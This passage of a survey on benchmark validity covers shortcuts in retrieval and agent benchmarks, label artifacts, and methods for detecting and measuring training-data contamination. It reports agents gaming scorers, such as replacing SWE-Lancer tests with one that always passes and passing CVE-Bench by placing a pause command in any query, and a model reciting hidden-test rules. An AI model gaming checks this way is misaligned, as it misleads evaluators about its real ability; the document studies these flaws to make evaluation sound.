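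Reporting only the difference can hide a problem. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's answerability rose only from 0.338 to 0.418, because its accuracy with the gold documents fell from 0.838 to 0.432. Liu and colleagues argue that SeedRG preserves difficulty because the chains of facts keep their structure. The fall in accuracy suggests otherwise, since GPT-5 had all the necessary documents and still failed on more than half of the rebuilt questions. The new names may make the passages harder to follow, or some rebuilt questions may be faulty.

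SeedRG discards items that a model answers from memory, which guarantees part of the drop in accuracy when models answer without documents. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also falls for three models other than GPT-4o-mini, which generated the rebuilt sets.

The evidence that the original questions can be answered from memory is much stronger than the evidence that they hide which retrieval system is best. With GPT-5 as the language model, the gap between the best and worst of four systems was 2.7 points (2 of 74 questions) on the original HotpotQA questions and 17.6 points (13 questions) on the rebuilt ones. A leak that reaches every system should narrow the gaps between them, but a leak in half of the items would only halve those gaps, so the rebuilt questions must also differ in other ways, or chance played a part. With Claude, the gap hardly changed,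 from 9.4 points on the original questions to 10.8 on the rebuilt ones.

### Agents that do nothing

The simplest baseline for an agent benchmark is an agent that ends the task immediately. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer requests something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses, and the scorer checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

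The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues describe applies only to the idle agent, so subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses deserves credit, and one that wrongly changes the booking fails. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, which shows that active agents don't pass these tasks automatically. A better scorer would also check whether the agent looked up the ticket and explained the refusal.

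The edge-first benchmark would have the same fault if the team added harmless changes to test for false alarms, because an empty review would pass all of those items.

Zhu and colleagues used their experience with such flaws to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. The reporting criteria include publishing the results of trivial agents. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in reporting. The table lists the main measured flaws, including two in CVE-Bench, which was a separate case study.

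| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | An unchanged database counts as success on forbidden requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
| τ-bench (airline) | A reply that lists the whole database passes if it contains the right text | A trivial agent scores 40% |
| WebArena | The judge accepts an empty reply when no answer exists, and text matching ignores irrelevant additions | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
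| SWE-Lancer | The agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | A score of 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld | Changes to live websites broke the scoring | One agent's score 28 points too low on browser tasks |
| CVE-Bench | A command in a log counts as a successful attack | Scores 32.5% too high |
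| CVE-Bench | The agent can contact a server that only the attacked application should reach | Success rates fell by 10% after the repair |

The 40% for listing every answer probably combines the 38% of airline tasks that an idle agent passes with the 2% that accept copied database text.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then uses the delay to infer the contents. The scorer only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues corrected this and the server flaw, and they report that the two fixes together reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. They noticed the server flaw because agents passed the attack it affected suspiciously often in trial runs.

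These CVE-Bench flaws have been repaired, but it is less clear whether those in τ-bench have. The *τ-bench* project page now directs users to a successor, τ²-bench, which includes code fixes. According to the software vendor Future AGI, the developers no longer update the original tasks, and a 2026 version called τ³-bench contains more than 75 task fixes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26.

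The published reasons for these changes include wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and unclear instructions. None of these reasons shows that an idle agent now fails, so anyone using a newer version should test it with an idle agent. Older scores on WebArena, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and OSWorld also mean little unless their source names the version of the benchmark and the scorer.

Some newer benchmarks include more demanding trivial baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which checks its own design against the list, asks agents to improve published machine-learning methods for science. It compares their results with a baseline that only tunes the existing method's settings, to estimate how much of an agent's gain could come from routine tuning.

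### Patterns in the labels

Text that a language model writes for a benchmark can also contain giveaways. DetectRL tests programs that distinguish human writing from AI writing. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, found simple chatbot patterns in 98.5% of the Claude-generated texts in DetectRL. Most begin with a phrase such as "Here is", and 448 contain refusals to do the task. A detector can label these texts correctly by recognising the phrase, without learning anything about the writing that follows.

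To test whether a detector relied on a suspected cue, Dingfelder and Riess added the cue to texts with the opposite label. They trained a detector on the Claude data, where it reached 99.9% accuracy, and then added a chatbot phrase introducing a seven-sentence abstract to the start of 560 human texts. The detector classified 492 of these texts as AI writing. After they removed the chatbot phrases from the training data and retrained the detector, it misclassified only 16.

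This shows that the detector relied on the phrases, but it may have learned other signals too. A detector trained on the original scientific abstracts performed equally well on original and cleaned texts from other fields. Dingfelder and Riess haven't rerun the whole benchmark on the cleaned data, so the effect of cleaning on its published scores is unknown.

The way an author assigns labels can create a similar pattern. Suppose a language model writes pairs of sentences, one careful and one exaggerated, and the author labels each sentence by the side of the pair it was written for. If the prompt for the careful side also produces sentences of a typical length, length predicts the label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels provenance-inherited, because they come from how the text was made and not from anyone reading it. Even if the labels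 are all correct, they may be useless for checking a judge, since a judge that only measures length would agree with them.

Chen and colleagues tested a predictor that sees only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It picked the preferred side in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs from a corpus that some of the team had helped to build. On four public sets, it was right for 55–67% of pairs. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs in all five datasets.

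One of these sets, RewardBench, limits the length of the better answer to keep judges from earning credit for preferring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the pattern, so the shorter answer is the better one in 59.7% of pairs.

The highest public figure, 67.4%, is for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, so inherited labels can't be the only cause. People may prefer answers with certain surface features, and a judge that follows those features would then be partly reproducing real preferences.

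Chen and colleagues propose blinded relabelling as a remedy. Three people independently label each sentence after reading it beside its evidence, without knowing which side of a pair or which system the sentence came from, and the majority decides the label. The researchers shuffle the sentences so that the labellers can't reconstruct the pairs.

Chen and colleagues have designed this procedure but not yet measured how much it changes a judge's apparent accuracy. Blinding ensures that the label reflects a reading of the sentence, but it doesn't change the sentence, so if the exaggerated sentences really are longer, length will still predict the new labels. An author would have to run the surface predictor again and perhaps rewrite some items.

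### Legitimate knowledge and remaining shortcuts

Liu and colleagues count every correct answer given without the documents as leakage. This makes sense for a test of retrieval, but a test of knowledge is meant to measure such answers. For example, an automated check flagged 1,601 questions, nearly half of the total, in *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine. Removing them would have biased the set toward facts that the checking models happened not to know. *OenoBench* kept the questions, compared the check with human judgements and published the flags as information for users.

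Filtering can also remove good items when a model guesses correctly by luck. A model that guesses independently three times on a four-option question has a 58% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75³), so a rule that rejects an item after any correct guess would discard more than half of a sound set. SeedRG can replace rejected items with little effort, but a team that writes its items by hand can't. Such a team could instead compare the average score with chance and look for the pattern that explains any excess.

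Selecting items that a model fails also distorts later scores. In shash42's example, an author keeps only the 30% of items that one model got wrong. That model scores 0% on them, but if the errors of different models were independent, an equally good new model would score 70%. Real errors are correlated, so the jump would be smaller, but part of it would still come from the selection, not progress.

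A baseline that scores at chance rules out only the shortcuts it could have used. Chen and colleagues note that a richer predictor might succeed where theirs fails. Some shortcuts also depend on the context that a no-context baseline withholds. A question may be meant to combine facts from two documents, but if only one of them mentions a date, a model can answer "when" by copying it. The no-context baseline would score near zero and miss this shortcut, but withholding one document at a time would reveal it.

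In the edge-first benchmark, a model that can't see the changed function will probably fail to find the defect. A model that can see it may find the defect by ordinary review, without listing any edge inputs. A low baseline score without the function would therefore show only that the model needs the code, which doesn't establish that it needs the edge-first method.

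## How can one tell that a model was trained on the benchmark?

A model that answers correctly without the material it should need may have found a pattern in the items, or it may have seen the answers in training. Knowing which happened is useful because a benchmark's author can rewrite an item that reveals its answer but can't remove one from a model's training data.

The method depends on what the tester can see. A tester who has the training data can search it for the benchmark's items. If the probabilities that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) are available, the tester can check whether it gives the text of the items suspiciously high probabilities. Testers of commercial models often have only the replies.

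### Searching the training data

To measure n-gram overlap, the tester splits each benchmark item into overlapping runs of *n* consecutive words (n-grams), looks them up in the training data and flags items with many matches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb: 8-gram overlap is suspicious if it covers more than 80% of an item.

The result depends on how the tester counts coverage. A 40-word question contains 33 overlapping 8-grams. If a web page copies the question but changes one word near the middle, eight of the 33 no longer match, so 76% of the 8-grams are covered. But 39 of the 40 words still belong to a matching 8-gram, so 97.5% of the words are covered. Changing every eighth word would remove all the matches.

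Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that the well-known analyses of GPT-3's training data and of the C4 web corpus used different n-gram lengths and text clean-up, so their results are not directly comparable. An n-gram search can also miss paraphrased items that still raise scores. It can produce false positives too. In the edge-first example, it would flag the discount function even if the training data contained only the code and not the repair. For most models, outsiders can't run the search because the developers don't publish the training data.

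### Canary strings

A canary is a unique string that an author puts in a benchmark's files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model reproduces it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, describe a version with a known error rate. The benchmark's author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and publishes only that one. A tester later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never saw the published string, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* is at most *k*/1,000. If the tester accuses the developer only when the string is in the top ten, the chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 1%.

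This guarantee requires that the author chose at random and that the choice didn't affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a file probably meets the second condition, unless people quote it in articles about the benchmark.

A canary string shows only that the model saw text containing it. Someone may have copied the items without the string, or a developer may have deleted it and kept the items. Canaries also can't help with benchmarks already published without one.

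### Reading token probabilities

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic problem of membership inference as determining whether a given record was in a model's training data, given access to the model. With a language model, the simplest approach is to check how high a probability the model assigns to the text, but a simple sentence can have a high probability even if the model was not trained on it.

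Min-K% therefore looks only at the least probable tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains some words that the model didn't expect, and training on the text should make them less surprising. The score is the average log-probability of the lowest K% of tokens, for example the lowest 20%. A refinement called Min-K%++ also considers how predictable each position is:

Min-K%(*x*) = average of log *p*(*t*)

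Min-K%++(*x*) = average of (log *p*(*t*) − *μ*)/*σ*

Both averages cover the K% least probable tokens in the text *x*. Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* given the text before it, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all tokens the model could produce at that position, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.1. If it gives a single alternative the other 0.9, the actual word is a surprise and contributes −3 to Min-K%++. If it instead spreads its probability over 30 words, five with 0.1 each and 25 with 0.02 each, the actual word is among the most likely and contributes +1. The word contributes the same amount to Min-K% in both cases.

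These scores rarely work well for single items. Braun reports that earlier tests on the open Pythia models performed barely above chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same collection. Most of the seen texts had appeared about once in training, and some unseen texts were nearly identical to seen ones. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such attacks often flag items that merely resemble a training item.

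Some published results looked much better because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so a classifier could separate the two groups by topic and style without querying the model. As with the surface predictors in the previous section, a tester can check for this by training a classifier on the texts alone. If it can tell the groups apart, a difference in the model's scores is weak evidence of training.

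### Pooling the evidence

Weak evidence that a model was trained on individual items can add up over a whole benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and tests whether a benchmark looks more familiar to the model than a reference set that the model hasn't seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared it with two other methods on 25 models. One, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a language model to write the reference set. The other, CoDeC, puts another item from the same dataset before each one, which should make the item easier to predict if the dataset is unfamiliar. Together, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%.

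In one part of the study, each dataset had only 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, and half of the 32 cases involved text from the training data. Dataset Inference was right in 28 cases and the version with a synthetic reference set in 12. CoDeC flagged every case, so it was right in 16. Dataset Inference did well because it had an unseen reference set from the same source. Without one, it can wrongly indicate training because of a difference in style.

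The item-order test, which Braun credits to Oren and colleagues, needs no reference set. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order and in many shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, the published order should not be systematically more probable than the shuffled ones. If it is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary, which is false if the author sorted the items by topic or difficulty. It also misses contamination if the training data contained the items as paraphrases, in another file format or one at a time.

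A negative result from any of these tests may just mean that the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest share of exposed items that a test based on average scores can detect with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate:

*l*(min) ≈ 2.486/(*e*√*m*)

If a benchmark has 400 items, and the average scores of seen and clean items differ by half the standard deviation of the clean ones, the test can reliably detect contamination only when the model has seen about 25% of the items or more. If the training data contained a tenth of the benchmark, the test would probably find nothing. Detecting 5% at the same score difference would take a benchmark of about 10,000 items.

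Even this formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, its predictions failed in all nine test settings that had passed their validity checks, because the approximation is poor for small samples. A second procedure that simulates the actual test gave more conservative sample sizes.

### Looking inside the model

A tester with the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Braun trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from the residual stream, the main channel between a model's layers. If the probe separates benchmark items from comparable unseen items better than is possible from their wording alone, the model may represent familiar text differently.

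The probe reads the activations before the model sees the answer, because a probe applied afterward might detect only whether the model finds the answer plausible. That would be true of a contaminated model, but also of any model that can solve the problem.

The method worked in simulations but not on real models. Differences in wording between the two sets affected the probe's accuracy, so Braun subtracted an estimate of that effect. The uncertainty in that estimate was larger than the chance variation in the original significance test. Once Braun included it, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The probe also detected no contamination in models that researchers had contaminated on purpose. This single-author preprint therefore leaves open whether models have any such internal sign of familiarity.

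### When the tester sees only replies

The simplest test that needs only the model's replies is to give it the first half of an item and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the item if the text is long and unusual, but weak evidence if the ending is short or conventional, because the first half may suggest it. Failing the test doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the item, since a model can benefit from an item without being able to recite it. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that replies alone are enough to detect contaminated items in bug-fixing benchmarks. Concern about contamination has already led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified.

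Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoid giving the model any part of the text they look for. They tested four base models, which have finished their main training but not the later training to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and the researchers let it keep writing after its answer. They then compared the extra text with all the other items in the test set. They defined three levels of match:

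- Level 1 requires the complete question.
- Level 2 also requires all the answer options, or any passage or examples that belong to the question.
- Level 3 also requires the reference answer, which for most programming tasks means the full reference program.

The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases, renamed variables and equivalent programs do not count as matches. All parts must occur together in one generated item. The table gives the share of items that matched at level 3.

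| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
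| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An innocent explanation for the high figures is very unlikely. After one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble". After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items it produced matched the benchmark completely.

Qin and colleagues make an exception for WinoGrande and don't count its matches as evidence of leakage. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other without having memorised it. They also warn that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data were clean.

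The strict rule can miss many problems that a model was trained on. ERNIE can reproduce nearly all of HumanEval, but its match rate on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more tests, was only 6.1%. ERNIE was surely trained on most of these problems, so the rate is probably low because the two benchmarks have different reference programs.

Qin and colleagues also calculate an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, and its rank among the four models drops from first to last. The score doesn't estimate ability, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. The published GSM8K figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others, and it may have memorised some of the others too.

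The base-model results don't show a trend, although the paper's title claims that contamination is accelerating. They cover four models at one point in time, and two of those show little leakage. Only a smaller experiment on agents compares a model with its predecessor. In that experiment, a language model looked for cases where an agent stated a rule that existed only in the hidden tests. It found them in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In one case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that a music task's hidden tests checked. This is weaker evidence than a copied misspelling, because harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges.

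### Does context help or hurt?

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC for testers who can see only a model's replies. The tester asks the model to predict the next token at selected positions in a text, once with only the preceding text and once with similar documents from the same dataset added in front. The extra documents usually correct wrong predictions on unfamiliar text, but on memorised text the model is already right more often, and the documents can disturb its predictions.

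The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. For a patent text in one model's training data, the extra documents corrected 2 predictions and made 11 worse, so the score is 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent text from after the model's training, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document where a change is more likely.

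In tests on 11 open base models with known training data, the method reached an average AUC of 0.952, meaning that a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. Min-K% reached 0.599 in the same comparison, where 0.5 is chance. But the unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training cutoff, so differences in topic or style may have contributed to these results.

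The method was much less useful on commercial models. Two Claude models mostly answered as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets the models had probably seen scored close to new ones. A very capable model already predicts most tokens correctly, which leaves few changes to count.

Lau and colleagues conclude that a model's replies alone can't prove that its developer used specific data. Many benchmarks have a public training set, which developers may legitimately use, as well as a test set. Even a reliable score might not show whether a model was trained on the test set or only on the training set, which is what matters most to a benchmark author. In the study by Zarzecki and colleagues, CoDeC gave similar scores to both kinds of set, and a method based on the same idea may have the same problem.

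### New items of matched difficulty

Another approach is to write new items and see whether the score drops. GSM1k, the best-known example, contains new school mathematics problems commissioned to match GSM8K in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. A model that has learned the skill should do equally well on both sets.

Suppose the edge-first team has 200 published items and writes 200 new ones. A model solves 156 of the published items (78%) and 132 of the new ones (66%). The standard error of the 12-point difference is

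√(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) ≈ 0.045

and the 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 4.5 points, or about 3 to 21 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the interval doesn't distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty. Suppose the model has seen neither set and solves 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. The same scores can then result from the mix of items:

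| Set | Easy items | Hard items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% |
| New | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% |

A team can check whether the new items are harder by testing a model from before the benchmark's publication. If that older model scores 70% on the published items and 60% on the new ones, difficulty probably explains 10 points of the tested model's 12-point drop. The remaining 2 points have an interval of about −11 to +15 if we treat the four scores as independent, so a drop that looked significant would no longer be significant.

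The same problem affects MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues repeated its comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They give no confidence intervals. Counting each task once and ignoring the pairing between original and modified tasks gives intervals of about 0 to 27 points for DeepSeek's drop and 3 to 28 points for Kimi's. A paired analysis would probably narrow both. The drops may reflect familiarity with the original tasks, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder for all models.

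### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to test for contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated models with half the questions in each of six benchmarks, kept the other half for comparison, and then tried ten detection methods.

In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary model on worked solutions to the test questions, and several methods could detect this at first. The researchers then trained the model on other questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The average AUC of one detection method, based on the probability the model assigns to a text, fell from about 0.75 to 0.61 and approached chance with more training. The benchmark scores stayed inflated, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the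 test questions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how strongly unusual responses can change the model. They argue that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on contaminated ones, which removes the difference the detectors rely on. When they turned off clipping, the AUC stayed at about 0.73.

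A second experiment added the contamination at the very end of training, to models that could already reason. Most detection methods then did little better than guessing, because the models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so individual results are noisy, but the averages show the same pattern.

Lau and colleagues found that the signal mostly survived later training. But the texts were in their models' main training data, and the later stages did not include this kind of reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, and Wang and colleagues' result is more relevant to a current reasoning model.

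### Can a test prove training?

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence that a developer trained a model on a benchmark item. Such evidence requires a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the same model if it had been trained without the item. Measuring that rate would mean training many such models, which is far too expensive and requires training data that outsiders don't have.

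They also reject the usual substitutes. Newer texts differ from older ones in topic and style. Texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have collected the data much earlier, so the test could easily miss real training. Unpublished drafts fail because a model can pick up details of the published version from other sources. If J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, a model trained on reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign the published name a higher probability. Similarly, a model might have learned a benchmark's questions from articles about them.

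Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random canaries, verbatim extraction of long texts, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that an author adds to the wording. The continuations in the study by Qin and colleagues come close to verbatim extraction, since no article about HumanEval would teach a model four consecutive problems with their reference programs. Watermarks seem less practical for benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite reliable detection when 5% of the training text is watermarked, but a benchmark makes up far less of a large model's training data.

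Other researchers offer guarantees for a different question. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, want to select clean items and don't try to convict a developer. Their method presumes that every item is contaminated and keeps only those that look clean enough:

1. The tester collects items that the models are known to have trained on and gives each a familiarity score, such as Min-K%++.
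2. Each candidate item gets a p-value based on how many of the known items look no more familiar. If a candidate looks less familiar than all of 199 known items, its p-value is 1/200.
3. If there are several models, the tester uses the largest p-value for each item, so an item has to look clean for all of them.
4. A standard selection rule then limits the expected share of contaminated items among those it keeps, for example to 10%.

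The basic version discards most clean items. In one test with a 10% limit, it kept only 9% of them, and an improved version kept 45%. The improved version's guarantee holds only for large samples.

The guarantee also holds only if the known training items resemble the contaminated candidates. If the models saw the known items many times and the benchmark only once, the benchmark will look clean by comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest taking the known items from public training sets and disclosed sources, matched for topic and length, but outsiders can't check how often a closed model saw them. The selection may also favor hard items because these tend to look unfamiliar, so scores on the selected items may not match those on the full benchmark.

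Both positions can be right, because a method can limit the average error over a selected set without proving anything about a single item. Accusing a particular developer requires either a random choice made before training or a long text that the model could hardly have produced without having trained on it. The item-order test meets the first requirement if the author shuffled the items at random before publishing them.

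### What a benchmark author can do

Benchmark authors can prepare for contamination tests even if they can't see a model's weights or training data. Before publication, they can shuffle the items and add a random canary string, which takes almost no effort. Only someone with access to the model's token probabilities can later test whether it favors the published order over other orders, or the canary over other random strings.

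The most useful step is probably to write more items than needed, divide them at random and publish only one part. Both parts then have the same expected difficulty, and the confidence interval accounts for chance differences. If the model scores higher on the public part by more than chance would explain, publication raised the score. The author has to block web access during the comparison so that the model can't find answers online. The Harry Potter objection matters less here, because a score raised by articles about the benchmark is misleading too.

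With 100 items in each part and scores near 70%, the 95% interval for the difference between the two scores is about ±13 points, falling to about ±7 with 300 items in each. A small team can therefore detect only large effects. Testing a commercial model also sends the private items to its provider, so the author should hold some of them back for later rounds.

Testers can also change an item so that the old answer becomes wrong. Qin and colleagues describe an earlier finding that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after the testers changed the task to contradict it. The edge-first team could change the shop's pricing rules so that the discount starts above 100 euros, which would make the new code correct. A model that still reports the old defect may be reciting it, or it may have learned that these benchmarks always contain a threshold error. Making the same kind of change to private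 items would help distinguish these explanations.

The author should also publish enough detail for others to interpret the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what the audit looked for, what access it had, how the testers calibrated the detector and analysed false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of the training data more reliable than any statistical test, so asking the developer for them is also worthwhile.

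None of these precautions detects contamination from before the benchmark existed, which is a risk if the edge-first team takes its functions from public projects. The contamination would then affect the public and private parts equally, the training data would not contain the canary, and the model would not have seen the published order. To avoid this, the team would have to write new code or change the old code enough that the known repair no longer works.

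## How much does training contamination raise scores, and what limits it?

To measure how many points contamination adds, researchers need scores on the same items with and without exposure, so they usually deliberately contaminate models. Evidence that a benchmark was in a model's training data isn't enough, because a model can see an item once among trillions of words and gain nothing from it.

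### An experiment with known exposure

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) generated 2,048 programming tasks that a model can solve only by guessing or by having seen the answer. Each task has a unique key and offers four possible values for one setting in a short program. For instance, a Python task that filters records by a minimum value might offer 3, 5, 7 or 9 as the minimum. A private list links each key to its correct value, and the task contains no clue to which value is correct. Singh ran all four versions of each program on hidden test data and kept a task only if one version passed every test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

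Singh then split the tasks into two balanced halves and trained two adapted copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, one on the answers to the first half and one on the answers to the second. Both copies also trained on the same unrelated material. Every task has a score from a copy that saw its answer and one from a copy that didn't, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Singh repeated the procedure for tasks in Python and in SQL, a database language.

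| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after renaming of fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | 4.09 | 4.51 |

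Exposure raised the score in all four cases. The average effect is 6.33 points, but the largest effect is three times the smallest, and Singh gives no interval for the average. The intervals in the table reflect only the variation between tasks. Singh trained each copy once, so another run might give a somewhat different effect.

These gains are small, given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. Gemma's 35.67% on SQL matches what the leakage formula from the first section predicts for a model that has learned 14% of the answers and guesses the rest. For Mistral on SQL, the share learned is 4%. One likely reason the gains are small is that Singh applied the trained changes at reduced strength, multiplying them by a factor between 0.28 and 0.44. The experiment shows that exposure can raise scores, but the size of the gain depends partly on the experimenter's settings. Singh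 doesn't claim that this size matches the effect of ordinary contamination from the web.

The effect persisted when the tasks were reworded, which Singh takes as evidence that contamination matters beyond the exact text. But the key stayed the same in every version of a task, so the model only had to recognise the key and recall its value. Most benchmark questions have no such key, so rewording them may remove the cue that the model needs to recall the answer.

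### Memorised solutions

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to practically zero.

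The clean models also scored practically zero, so they had no mathematical ability for a leaked solution to improve. A model that can already solve some of the problems might learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to a reworded problem. The experiment can't rule this out, because its models are far smaller than those developers release.

A single copy of the test set in the training data made the solutions much more predictable to most of the models, yet their scores hardly changed. The solutions became more predictable to these models than unlimited training on clean text would have made them, if the trend in the clean models' results had continued. A detector that reads token probabilities could therefore correctly report such contamination even though the published score was still sound.

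One reason for the gap between probabilities and scores is that the model has to write out a whole solution. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, because a memorised text becomes more predictable as it goes on, but length has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, from 0 to 1 for the largest model trained on 316 copies. Accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400.

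Raising the sampling temperature cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in lightly contaminated ones. To check for contamination, an evaluator could therefore rerun a benchmark at a higher temperature and look for an unusually large drop, but someone would first have to show that this works on larger models.

Training on more fresh text also diluted the effect of the leaked copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's public training set made the test solutions more predictable for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies. It made them less predictable for models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot some of what they had memorised. The number of leaked copies is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the final score.

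### Duplicates in meaning

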